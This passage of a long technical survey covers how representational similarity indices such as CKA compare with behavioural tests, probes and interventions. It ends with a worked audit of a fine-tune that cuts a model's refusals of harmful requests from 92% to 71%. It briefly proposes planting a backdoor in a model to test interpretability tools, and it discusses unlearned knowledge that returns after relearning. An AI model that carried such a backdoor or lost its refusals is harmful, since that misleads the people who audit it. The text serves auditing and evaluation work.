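Two networks can also have the same hidden representations but different outputs, as with the image classifier that seemed to forget a class when only its last layer had changed. If we swap the rows of $W_2$ for "cat" and "dog" and leave $W_1$ unchanged, CKA at the hidden layer stays at 1, but the network now mislabels every cat and dog it used to label correctly.

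### Which solutions fix the similarity table

A network can also carry information that its readout cancels. Suppose the task is to output $x_1$ and ignore a second input $x_2$, which has the same variance and is uncorrelated with $x_1$. One network copies $x_1$ into a single hidden unit. Another has two hidden units, $x_1+5x_2$ and $5x_2$, and subtracts the second unit from the first. Both networks output exactly $x_1$, but $x_2$ dominates the second network's hidden layer, so CKA between the two hidden layers is about 0.02.

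Braun and colleagues pick out four classes of weights that reach the lowest possible training error. The classes differ in what else the weights minimise. In the table, $H$ is the hidden-layer representation of the training inputs.

| Class of solution | What else it minimises | Hidden-layer similarity table |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost free |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$ | Almost free |
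| Minimum representation-norm | $\lVert H\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Fixed |
| Minimum weight-norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Fixed |

General linear solutions agree on the training inputs but may give different outputs for new inputs. Least-squares solutions are the clearest case of a free table because they all compute the same output for every input, including new ones.

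Braun and colleagues call the representation task-agnostic when the table is free, and task-specific when the training data alone determine the table. The name "task-agnostic" is a little misleading, since the hidden layer must still contain whatever the task needs.

A single hidden unit shows why small norms determine the table. If the task requires its incoming weight $w_1$ and outgoing weight $w_2$ to satisfy $w_1w_2=1$, the sum $w_1^2+w_2^2$ is 2 when both weights are 1, but about 10,000 when they are 100 and 0.01. Minimising the norms therefore rules out stretching. It also rules out carrying $x_2$, which would increase the norms too. Rotations and reflections of the hidden layer remain possible because they do not affect the norms, but they do not affect CKA either.

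For the minimum representation-norm class, the formula for the table amounts to

$$HH^\top=\left(\hat Y\hat Y^\top\right)^{1/2},$$

where $\hat Y$ holds the network's outputs on the training inputs. The hidden layer's similarity table is the matrix square root of the outputs' own table. Within this class, a similarity index on the hidden layer really does measure function, at least on the training inputs. The table for the minimum weight-norm class also depends on how similar the inputs were to begin with, so the two classes can have different tables for the same function.

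To illustrate this, Braun and colleagues used 16 items, such as a pea, arranged in a tree of categories. They found a general solution whose hidden activations formed a picture of an elephant, and its similarity table did not reflect the tree. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items closer together in the tree had more similar activations.

### Comparing networks that drift among solutions

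Braun and colleagues then simulated networks that moved at random among the solutions of one class, so their weights kept changing while their outputs on the training inputs stayed the same. They compared pairs of these networks using RSA. If either network was task-agnostic, the RSA score rose and fell unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. The score stayed constant between task-specific networks, though it was below 1 when they came from different classes.

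The simulated task had only four training examples, which make six pairs, so each RSA value is a correlation between two lists of six numbers. Swings this large would probably be rarer with more inputs. But the proof that the table is nearly unconstrained does not depend on the simulation.

They also tested linear prediction, which fits a regression from one system's activations to another's. Neuroscientists often use it to compare a model with brain recordings, and take a good fit as evidence that the two process information alike. Here the fit depended mostly on the class of solution, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. Task-agnostic networks predicted other networks well, even those with a different function. Task-specific networks had discarded the irrelevant inputs, so they predicted task-agnostic ones badly.

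Part of this result also comes from the small size of the task. If a hidden layer responds to four inputs with four linearly independent patterns, a regression on those patterns can fit any four target values perfectly. But even in larger tasks, a layer that keeps all the information about the input predicts other layers well, whatever task its network performs.

In a third simulation, Braun and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to the hidden layer at the start of a random walk. The decoder soon stopped working, although the network's outputs had not changed. A researcher who trains a probe on one checkpoint of a model and reuses it on a later one could therefore conclude that information has disappeared when only its format has changed and a new probe would find it.

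### Elephants in a digit classifier

Nobody has a complete description of the solutions for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues tested whether the same freedom exists in practice. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. At first, the hidden layer's similarity table grouped the images by digit. They then retrained the network so that its activations on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants when drawn as a grid, with one row per image and one column per unit. Throughout, they required the predicted digit to stay the same for every training image.

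This condition is weaker than the one in the linear case, because it allows the probability of the predicted digit to change as long as the digit stays the same, and it does not cover images outside the training set. The elephants therefore show that the hidden layer can vary greatly while the labels stay correct, but they do not show that the two networks have the same outputs.

A second experiment used changes that preserve the outputs exactly:

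1. Scale a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor.
2. Add units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.
3. Duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies.
4. Change the weights from input directions that never vary in the data, such as corner pixels that are always black.

The first three changes leave the output the same for any image, and the fourth does so for any image within the range of the data. Using changes like these, Braun and colleagues made the similarity table task-agnostic without altering the network's function.

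### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Trained networks often arrive at similar hidden layers, even though many different ones would produce the same outputs. Braun and colleagues prove that better accuracy on new data cannot explain this similarity in linear networks, because the solutions that do best on a second, unseen dataset can still have almost any hidden-layer table.

Robustness to noisy inputs does not explain it either. Adding independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the inputs gives an expected error of

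$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2+\text{constant}.$$

This depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which is the same however the network divides the work between its layers.

Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise in both layers, the expected error over $P$ training examples is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert H\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+\text{constant}\right),$$

and the minimum representation-norm solutions are exactly the ones that minimise it. The stretched unit shows why. When its activation is 100 times larger, a small error in its outgoing weight does 100 times as much damage to the output. If all 100 units originally contributed equally to both norms, stretching one multiplies the sum of the norms by about 51.

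Braun and colleagues found similar behaviour in ReLU networks. They trained eight on MNIST and made the four kinds of change to each. None of the changes affected test error when there was almost no noise. With noise in the weights, the networks with scaled, added or duplicated units deteriorated faster than the originals, although duplication did less harm because the noise in the two copies partly averaged out. Noise in the inputs harmed only the networks whose weights from unvarying pixels had been changed, because the noise made those pixels vary.

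A similarity index can therefore show differences that an ordinary accuracy test misses. Two networks with the same test accuracy but a low CKA may differ greatly in how well they tolerate changes to their weights. CKA is symmetric, so it can't show which network is more fragile, but adding noise to each network's weights and measuring accuracy again would. PWCCA would not detect the stretched unit.

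The result depends on the noise having the same absolute size for every weight in a layer. If the noise is proportional to each weight, the stretched unit does no harm, because its outgoing weight is 100 times smaller and the error in that weight shrinks by the same factor. Whether a low CKA indicates fragility therefore depends on the kind of disturbance the network will face.

Braun and colleagues suggest that a preference for small norms could explain why separately trained networks often resemble each other. This preference can come from an explicit penalty on large weights, or from gradient descent itself, the standard training method. They stress that only some training procedures have this tendency.

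### Equal and nearly equal outputs in language models

Language models and most classifiers have more restricted last layers. The model turns an input $x$ into a final representation $f(x)$, and each possible next token or class $y$ has its own vector $g(y)$. The probabilities are

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y')\right)}.$$

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known theorem about such models. If two of them give exactly the same probabilities for every input and every $y$, their final representations differ only by an invertible linear map. The theorem requires the representations and the vectors $g(y)$ to span the whole space. A language model can easily meet this condition because its vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions.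 The last layer then cannot contain a signal like $x_2$ that the readout cancels. The map can still stretch the representations, so CKA can be low, but PWCCA has to be 1.

That guarantee no longer holds when the outputs are only nearly equal. Suppose two classifiers both give "truck" a probability of 99.9%. The first gives "ship" 0.09% and "horse" 0.01%, and the second does the reverse. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, is only about 0.002. But the final representation also determines the ratio of "ship" to "horse", which is 9 to 1 in the first model and 1 to 9 in the second.

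Nielsen and colleagues prove that models can come arbitrarily close in KL divergence while their representations stay far from any linear match. In an artificial series of model pairs, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001.

Their example from real training is less convincing. Two CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional last layers had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but an average canonical correlation of only 0.55. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one classifier and between automobiles and horses in the other. However, the two classifiers also gave quite different probabilities. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, higher than at the start of the artificial series, so a finer behavioural test would have distinguished them.

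Nielsen and colleagues also propose such a test. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so the difference between 0.09% and 0.01% counts as much as the difference between 90% and 10%. They prove that models close enough by this measure must have similar final representations. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were too far apart for the proof to apply. In small synthetic tasks, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations.

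### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that internal differences between networks with identical outputs can matter a great deal. They studied networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each hidden unit's activations also form a picture, which makes the whole computation visible.

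Their main example is a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. An evolutionary algorithm altered the weights and structure of the networks that generated the pictures. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network as an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

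In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units form an irregular patchwork, and the two sides match only in the final picture. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes what should be one thing in several separate pieces, and entangled because pieces that should be independent affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

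Kumar and colleagues' second line of evidence comes from changing one weight at a time. In the evolved network, this can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, but in the trained network it produces meaningless distortions. Braun and colleagues' weight-noise test is similar, but it measures how much error a change causes, while Kumar and colleagues judge by eye whether the change makes sense.

The pictures of individual units are open to an objection, because a rotation of the hidden layer could turn tidy pictures into messy ones without changing CKA. Kumar and colleagues reply that the trained network's patterns are too fine and irregular for a rotation to tidy up. They also looked at principal components instead of single units, and changed the weights along random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the evolved one continued to vary in meaningful ways. None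 of this evidence is a similarity index, so we can't infer from it how low CKA between the two networks would be.

It is also unclear how much of the difference is due to gradient descent. People on Picbreeder chose among mutated versions of a picture, so they indirectly favoured networks whose mutations looked good. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives this as a reason why changes to the evolved networks are so meaningful. Changing a weight therefore tests a property that the Picbreeder networks were indirectly selected for and the trained network never needed. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find well-organised solutions, though only within a narrow range of network depth and connectivity.

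The evidence that large language models have the same problem is only suggestive. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that it had separate procedures for the same sum. Later models get both right, which Kumar and colleagues say could mean either that the procedures have merged or that each has improved. Correct answers cannot settle the question, and GPT-3's wrong answers are a difference in behaviour, whereas the skull example shows different insides behind the same output. Studies of a model's insides are better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite one of a network trained on the board game Othello, which had learned many narrow rules for particular positions instead of the general rules of the game.

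Internal differences matter in practice when a network learns something new, because further training starts from the existing weights. Two networks with identical outputs may respond very differently to the same fine-tuning. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* argues that well-organised networks are less prone to losing old abilities as they learn new ones. Tests of a network's current outputs cannot directly measure how prone it is to this loss.

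### A proof that similar representations imply similar function

The proof by Almudévar and Ortega that similar representations guarantee similar function does not contradict the example in which two networks share a hidden layer but label cats and dogs differently. Their "function" is what an ideal readout could get from a layer, not what the network's own readout computes. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the correct label, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ the two representations. The representations are functionally similar if

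$$I(Y;Z_2\mid Z_1)=I(Y;Z_1\mid Z_2)=0,$$

where $I(Y;Z_2\mid Z_1)$ is the information that $Z_2$ adds about $Y$ for someone who already knows $Z_1$. They are representationally similar if the same holds with the input $X$ in place of $Y$.

The proof is that if $Z_2$ adds no information about the input, it adds none about any label that depends only on the input. By the same reasoning, two layers that are equally informative about dog breeds in this sense are also equally informative about whether the animal is a dog. Almudévar and Ortega confirmed this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 larger groups. They found that layers were at least as similar for the groups as for the classes, apart from rare exceptions, which they attribute to noise in training.

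Applied to the linear networks from earlier in this section, these definitions give the following results:

| Pair of hidden layers | CKA | Same outputs? | Same information about the input? | Same information about the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit stretched, readout compensates | 0.10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same layer, readout changed | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| With and without $x_2$ | 0.02 | Yes | No | Yes |

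In the last row, the layers contain the same information about the task but different information about the input, so the implication holds in only one direction.

They also base their advice to stitch in both directions on their definition of functional similarity. They call a stitch perfect if the stitched network has the same loss as the receiver, and claim that two representations are functionally similar exactly when perfect stitches exist both ways. One half of this claim does not hold in general. Its proof shows only that both layers contain the same amount of information about the label, not that they contain the same information.

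Suppose two classifiers each answer a balanced yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, make independent errors, and have a layer that holds only their guess. Either guess can replace the other without changing the loss, so stitching works perfectly in both directions. But when the guesses agree, they are right 94% of the time, so each adds information that the other lacks. Stitching in both directions can show that one layer lacks information the other has, but passing the test does not prove that the two layers hold the same information. The proof that representational similarity implies functional similarity does not rely on that inference.

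Exact information is also too generous a standard for most purposes. An untrained layer that loses nothing about the input would count as equivalent to any trained layer that loses nothing either. Almudévar and Ortega therefore restrict which maps may be used to recover one layer from the other, and score the result as

$$1-\min_{\psi}\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert Z_2-\psi(Z_1)\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Var}(Z_2)},$$

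where $\psi$ ranges over the permitted maps. They calculate this in both directions and keep the lower value. Permitting more maps can only raise the score.

For the stretched unit, the score is 1 if $\psi$ can be any linear map, but about 0.04 if $\psi$ must be a rotation with one overall change of scale. In fully connected networks, CKA closely followed the score for rotation and scaling ($R^2=0.937$). So the CKA of 0.10 correctly indicates that rotating and rescaling one layer cannot bring it close to the other.

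## Which evidence should take precedence

The seven conflicts ended in different ways:

| Case | Index | Behavioural test | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with deleted components | CKA passed its threshold only after 97% of components had gone | A sentiment probe's accuracy fell from 80% to 63% | The researchers had made the deletions themselves, and CKA's formula explains why small components barely count |
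| Shifted data points | CKA near 0 | Same classification accuracy | The shift was at right angles to every direction the classifier used |
| Sixteen language models | CKA higher on hard problems than on easy ones | Most models failed the hard problems | Only partly settled: the difference shrinks within single benchmarks |
| Stitched networks | Low CKA between networks trained with and without labels | Stitching cost almost no accuracy | Networks known to use different cues stitched just as well |
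| Readable but unused property | None | A probe found phrase boundaries in BERT | Removing them did not hurt word prediction |
| Unlearning | CKA with the original near 1 | Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 9.1% | Brief relearning raised it to 80.0%, though only a retrained reference could make this conclusive |
| Same outputs, different insides | CKA of 0.10 | Identical outputs for every input | A proof that both results are correct |

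Always favouring the behavioural test would have worked for the first three rows and failed for the next three. The rows are not a random sample, so this doesn't show how often each measure is wrong. But in every row, any progress researchers made came from something beyond the original two measurements, such as knowledge of how they had built the networks, an intervention or further training.

There are four main views about which evidence deserves the most trust: behaviour, the similarity index, interventions, or whichever type of evidence suits the claim being made.

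### Behaviour as the standard

Ding and colleagues treat behaviour as the ground truth. In their view, researchers compare representations to understand what networks do, so an index should change when behaviour changes and stay the same otherwise. They call their benchmark a "counter-audit" because it tests the indices that people use to audit networks, using networks already known to differ. Researchers could test other interpretability tools in a similar way. For example, they could train a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misclassify certain inputs, and check whether a method for explaining predictions reveals it.

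If the behavioural test always takes precedence, the index is useless for settling conflicts, because it adds nothing when it agrees with the test and is wrong by definition when it disagrees. Yet we can't validate an index without some outside standard. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, point out that without one, researchers can only compare the index with other indices, check its stability, or see how it reacts to changes whose importance they have to argue for. They think this is why the choice of index is still open after a decade.

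A behavioural test scores a network in one way on some inputs, so it measures only part of what the network would do. We can therefore check an index against behaviour that we have measured, then use it to predict behaviour that we haven't, without arguing in a circle. For example, indices calculated on ordinary sentence pairs partly predicted how much fine-tuned copies of BERT would differ in accuracy on misleading pairs. Ding and colleagues also object to defining dissimilarity as the difference in accuracy on a few probing tasks, because a small set of probes may not capture every difference.

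But an index that predicts one kind of behaviour may not predict another. In the same study, the correlations with accuracy on corrupted images were close to zero. The behavioural test may also need validating, since a benchmark may not measure the ability it is named after. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks for this problem.

The outside standard can be something other than behaviour. Khaous and Wisniewski use the acoustics of vowels. Two resonances of the vocal tract distinguish most vowels. They depend on the tongue's height and how far back it is, and ordinary signal processing can measure them from a recording. These measurements give a map of each language's vowels that doesn't depend on the models under comparison. RSA then measures how well a model's activations reproduce the distances on the map. Across 15 languages, the median score was 0.90 for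 pretrained speech and audio models, 0.85 for spectral features that involve no learning, and 0.50 for untrained networks.

Measured against these reference points, the advantage of pretrained models over spectral features is about a tenth of the distance between an untrained network and a perfect match. But the map covers only one property of speech, and there may be reasons for a good speech model to arrange vowels differently. Khaous and Wisniewski also warn that "reliability is not validity", because software that made the same mistake every time would produce a stable but incorrect map.

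### The index as evidence of what tests miss

The opposite view is that an index measures something real that no finite test can show. Suppose two models give the same answers to 1,000 randomly chosen inputs. We can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of inputs of that kind, but we have learned nothing about other kinds of input or the effects of further training. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) call benchmark scores "behavioral snapshots" and argue that interpretability could predict problems before they appear. They add that interpretability claims would have to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

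Two of the earlier cases support this view. In the unlearning experiments, CKA predicted what brief retraining would restore better than accuracy did. And networks with identical outputs but different hidden layers can differ in how well they tolerate noise in their weights. In both cases, the index gave researchers a reason to run another behavioural test, but they still needed that test to confirm the difference.

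A similarity index can also be a poor guide to what a network has learned. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report two features of strings of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a particular digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits contained an odd number of ones. The network learned to report both perfectly, even for new strings.

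Both features had the same function in the layer before the output, where each determined one of the two answers. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one for only about 5%, according to a later discussion of the experiment in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

A simplified version shows what this does to CKA. Suppose a layer has one direction for each feature, with a variance of 10 for the easy feature and 1 for the hard one. CKA with a network that computes only the easy feature is

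$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2+1^2}}\approx 0.995,$$

but with a network that computes only the hard feature it is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.10. The first network computes both features equally well.

Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern with RSA. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Two networks that computed the same pair of hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features.

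Easy features take up more of a network's representation than hard ones for at least two reasons. Networks learn the easy feature first, and features they learn early get a larger share of the representation. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways that are not linearly equivalent, which spreads the variance over more directions.

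A different index might not solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues note that ignoring variance altogether would introduce another large bias, because most directions in a representation can be noise. In this network, all but two dimensions were irrelevant to the output.

The index did detect a real similarity, since the networks that looked alike all computed the easy feature. The imbalance also affected later learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these representations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature. Accuracy on the original tasks could not have revealed this preference. But anyone who gave the index precedence over behaviour would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which networks compute the same features.

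### Interventions as the deciding evidence

A good reason to give interventions precedence is that they test what affects a network's output, whereas similarity indices and probes only observe the network. In the network with two features, shifting the activations along the direction for the hard feature reversed the hard answers without changing the easy ones. This showed that the network used the hard feature despite its low variance.

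Before intervening on a network, a researcher has to choose which features to target. Lampinen and colleagues point out that these targets usually come from regression, principal components or clustering, which favour features with high variance. An intervention can therefore confirm that a feature matters without showing that the researcher has found every feature that matters.

A strong intervention can also hide other causes. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever $a+b$ is positive, where $a$ and $b$ are two internal signals that normally range from −1 to 1. Setting $a$ to 10 makes the model refuse every request, and setting it to −10 makes it refuse none, so $a$ seems to control refusal alone, even though $b$ has just as much influence in normal use.

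Or the intervention may act through a route the model does not normally use. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites earlier work on this problem, in which patching one part of a representation changes the output through a dormant parallel pathway. It can happen with only two neurons:

1. Neuron A tracks some property, but no later layer uses it.
2. Neuron B affects the output, but it is 0 for every real input.
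3. A researcher patches the direction midway between the two neurons, copying its value from an input where A is 2 into a run where A is 0.
4. The patch raises both neurons by 1. B is now active, so the output changes.

The researcher would conclude that the model uses the property, although in normal operation it never does.

Interventions also need a behavioural test to measure their effect, so they share its limitations. Removing a component may change the network's answers to the prompts in the test but affect its answers to other prompts differently. Interventions are hardly relevant to claims about geometry.

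### Disagreement in the philosophy of science

Another response to conflict is to use several methods and trust the majority. Philosophers call a result robust when techniques with different background assumptions support it. In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) argues that reasoning from robustness can lead to incorrect conclusions and offers little guidance when the techniques disagree.

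Counting how many methods agree is particularly risky with similarity indices because they share so many assumptions. A single distant outlier can make both CKA and Procrustes distance indicate that two networks are very different, even if all the other points are arranged identically, and in that case their agreement isn't independent evidence. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (Hey, 2015) replies to Stegenga, using examples from clinical research to defend robustness as an aim of inquiry. That aim is a reason to keep investigating a conflict, but it doesn't settle which result to believe in the meantime.

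The physicist Pierre Duhem explained in 1906 why a conflict does not reveal its own cause. A hypothesis $H$ yields a prediction $O$ only together with other assumptions $A_1,\dots,A_k$. If the prediction fails, logic tells us only that at least one of them is false:

$$(H\wedge A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_k)\Rightarrow O,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \neg O\Rightarrow \neg H\vee\neg A_1\vee\dots\vee\neg A_k .$$

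Suppose we hypothesize that compressing a model preserved its information about sentiment. The compressed model's CKA with the original is 0.99, but a sentiment probe trained on the original is less accurate on the compressed one. The information may be gone, in which case it was wrong to assume that CKA would detect the loss. It may also have survived in a form that the old probe can't decode, or the test sentences may have been unusual. More measurements of the same kind won't distinguish between these explanations. Training a new probe on the compressed model would help, because this doesn't require the information to be in its old format.

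Psychologists developed a systematic way to check what a measurement measures. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) recommends measuring at least two properties, each with at least two methods. A measurement has convergent validity if it agrees with other methods of measuring the same property, and discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measurements of other properties.

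For example, take 50 fine-tuned copies of a language model and measure how much each differs from the original in sentiment and in grammar. Use CKA on sentences chosen for each property, and also use a behavioural test of each. Suppose these are the correlations with CKA on the sentiment sentences:

| Other measurement | Property | Method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment test | Same | Different | 0.5 |
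| Grammar test | Different | Different | 0.5 |
| CKA on grammar sentences | Different | Same | 0.9 |

CKA predicts sentiment well in the first row, but it predicts grammar just as well, and its results are most consistent with one another on the wrong property. It evidently detects that a copy has changed but not what has changed. Measuring only sentiment would not have revealed this.

Researchers have begun to run comparable checks on probes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that high accuracy does not show that a probe has learned the intended concept, because the probe may have learned something correlated with that concept instead. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested each probe on every concept in the study. In the middle layers of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, the probes were almost perfect on their own concepts and no better than chance on the others, as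 discriminant validity requires. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) judges truth probes by five criteria: correlation, generalisation, manipulation, locality and selectivity.

### Precedence depends on the claim

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes from Michael Kane's work on educational testing the idea that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score. If so, neither CKA nor a behavioural test is valid or invalid in general. A CKA of 0.98 may justify concluding that the largest components have survived, but not that a model will behave as before.

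Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply similar reasoning to interpretability. They distinguish three levels of claim, illustrated here with a model's refusals:

- An association: certain activations predict whether the model will refuse.
- An effect of intervening: changing those activations changes how often it refuses.
- A counterfactual: for one harmful request that the model answered, a particular change would have made it refuse.

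Evidence for a claim at one level, such as association, does not establish a claim at the next, such as causation. If a probe predicts refusals perfectly, that is evidence that its direction is associated with refusal, but steering the model along that direction may still not change how often it refuses.

One objection is that this approach makes it too easy to explain away a conflict. Someone who claims that two models are equivalent, and then finds that their outputs differ, can always say that the claim was only about geometry. To prevent this, researchers need to state the claim, and the result that would count against it, before they take the measurements. These are four common claims with the evidence that bears on each:

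| Claim | Direct evidence | Indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "These models can be swapped on this task" | Agreement between their outputs on inputs typical of the task | Similarity indices, probes, stitching |
| "This information is present" | A probe that beats suitable controls, or outputs that require the information | Similarity indices |
| "The geometry changed" | A similarity index with suitable invariances | Outputs, probes |
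| "They compute the answer in the same way" | Matching interventions on both networks | Similarity indices, stitching, equal outputs |

When the claim is that one model can replace another, their behavioural agreement on the inputs that matter should take precedence over CKA, whether CKA is high or low. A low CKA is still a reason to test more widely, especially on unfamiliar inputs. If users plan to fine-tune or compress the model, testers should do so before running the behavioural test.

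Information can be present even when a probe finds nothing. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which is too slow for many practical purposes but lets a system calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Every intermediate result is encrypted too, so a simple probe would fail even though the system holds and uses the information.

The vowel study also illustrates why a similarity index is weak evidence about whether information is present. The map uses the first two resonances. When Khaous and Wisniewski used the first four resonances as a representation, its median score was only 0.76, lower than that of the spectral features. This representation contained the information needed for the map, but the extra measurements and a different way of calculating distances probably changed the arrangement.

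A similarity index is more direct evidence when "present" has a narrower meaning, namely that one layer can be recovered from another by rotation and rescaling alone. In fully connected networks, Almudévar and Ortega found that RSA tracked their score for this kind of recovery almost as closely as CKA did ($R^2=0.912$).

A behavioural test cannot refute a claim that the geometry changed, because many changes in geometry don't affect the output. The more serious problem is that the measured gap between representations depends on the choice of inputs. When Khaous and Wisniewski changed which vowel categories they compared, keeping the number fixed, the gap changed by 0.146 on average, although the gap they were trying to measure was only 0.0545. Increasing the number of categories from five to 28 changed it by only 0.005, so adding more inputs may not fix a problem caused by the choice of inputs.

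The hardest claim to establish is that two networks compute an answer in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues describe two ways for a network to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs, $x$ and $y$, is 1. Network A has one hidden unit for "at least one input is 1" and another for "not both are 1", and outputs 1 if both units are active. Network B has one unit for "only $x$ is 1" and another for "only $y$ is 1", and outputs 1 if either is active.

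The networks give identical outputs for all four possible inputs, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. CKA between their hidden layers is 0.20, which suggests a difference. But CKA with the original was even lower, 0.10, for the network in which only the scale of one unit had changed.

An intervention can show that the networks work differently. We run each on the input (1, 1) and replace one hidden unit's activation with its value from (0, 0). In network A, replacing the "not both" unit's activation changes the output from 0 to 1. In network B, no replacement has any effect, because both inputs produce the same hidden activations.

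*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes that RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance were "never intended to assert mechanistic or circuit equivalence". Interventions can't fully establish equivalence either. An intervention can reveal a difference between two networks, but if every intervention tried has the same effect on both, an untried one might still distinguish them. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

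## How to find out which measurement is at fault

When a similarity index and a behavioural test disagree, it makes sense to start with the quickest checks. An intervention on the network can take days, and it can't fix a comparison that used two different sets of prompts. The procedure below has five steps.

All of them use the same example, in which the model and its numbers are invented. A developer fine-tunes a language model that has 32 layers of 4,096 neurons each. On 200 harmful requests, linear CKA between the original and fine-tuned versions at layer 20 is 0.97, which suggests that little has changed. But the share of these requests that the model correctly refuses has fallen from 92% to 71%.

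### Step 1: Confirm that both measurements concern the same thing

If the developer had measured CKA on 200 ordinary questions and refusals on 200 harmful requests, the two results might not conflict, because fine-tuning may have changed only how the model handles harmful requests. Measuring CKA at the wrong layer or token position can also hide a change. A change that begins in layer 25 can't affect CKA at layer 20. And if only the last token's activations changed, averaging over a prompt of 50 tokens shrinks the change to a fiftieth of its size.

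The model versions also need checking. One test may have used rounded weights or a different system prompt, or a script may have loaded the original model twice. Two quick trials catch many such mistakes. Comparing the original with itself should give a CKA of 1 and refusal rates that differ only by chance, while a deliberately damaged copy should do worse on both measurements. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses both kinds of trial in a test for changes in behaviour.

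### Step 2: Check the index

With 4,096 neurons and 200 prompts, two sets of pure noise would have a CKA of about 0.95, so a value of 0.97 is little evidence of similarity by itself. The amount of inflation from the small sample depends on the effective number of dimensions. By the approximation used for the sixteen language models, debiased CKA would be about 0.96 with 50 effective dimensions, but only 0.36 if the activations varied equally in all 4,096. The developer can calculate the debiased value from the saved activations. Suppose it is 0.96.

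Next comes the shuffled-input null, the same calibration as for the language and vision models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses 200 shuffles and calculates

$$p=\frac{1+b}{200+1},$$

where $b$ is the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real pairing. The lowest possible value is about 0.005. If the prompts include several wordings of each request, the shuffles have to keep those wordings together. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) is a good example of reporting this control: its debiased CKA for shuffled pairs, calculated on 25,000 inputs, was at most 0.00054.

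Shuffling becomes more complicated when a study reports the highest similarity found among many layers. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that correcting this maximum for chance can reverse which of two pairs of models looks more alike, because the layers with the highest chance similarity set the threshold. The developer can avoid this by comparing layer 20 of one model only with layer 20 of the other.

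Two versions of one model will nearly always score higher than a shuffled null, however, so other fine-tuned copies are a more useful baseline. Repeating the fine-tuning with a different seed shows how much CKA varies by chance. The developer can also fine-tune a copy on data that should not affect refusals. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) calls this a placebo. If three placebos have a debiased CKA between 0.95 and 0.97 with the original, then a value of 0.96 can't be used to distinguish a harmful fine-tune from a harmless one.

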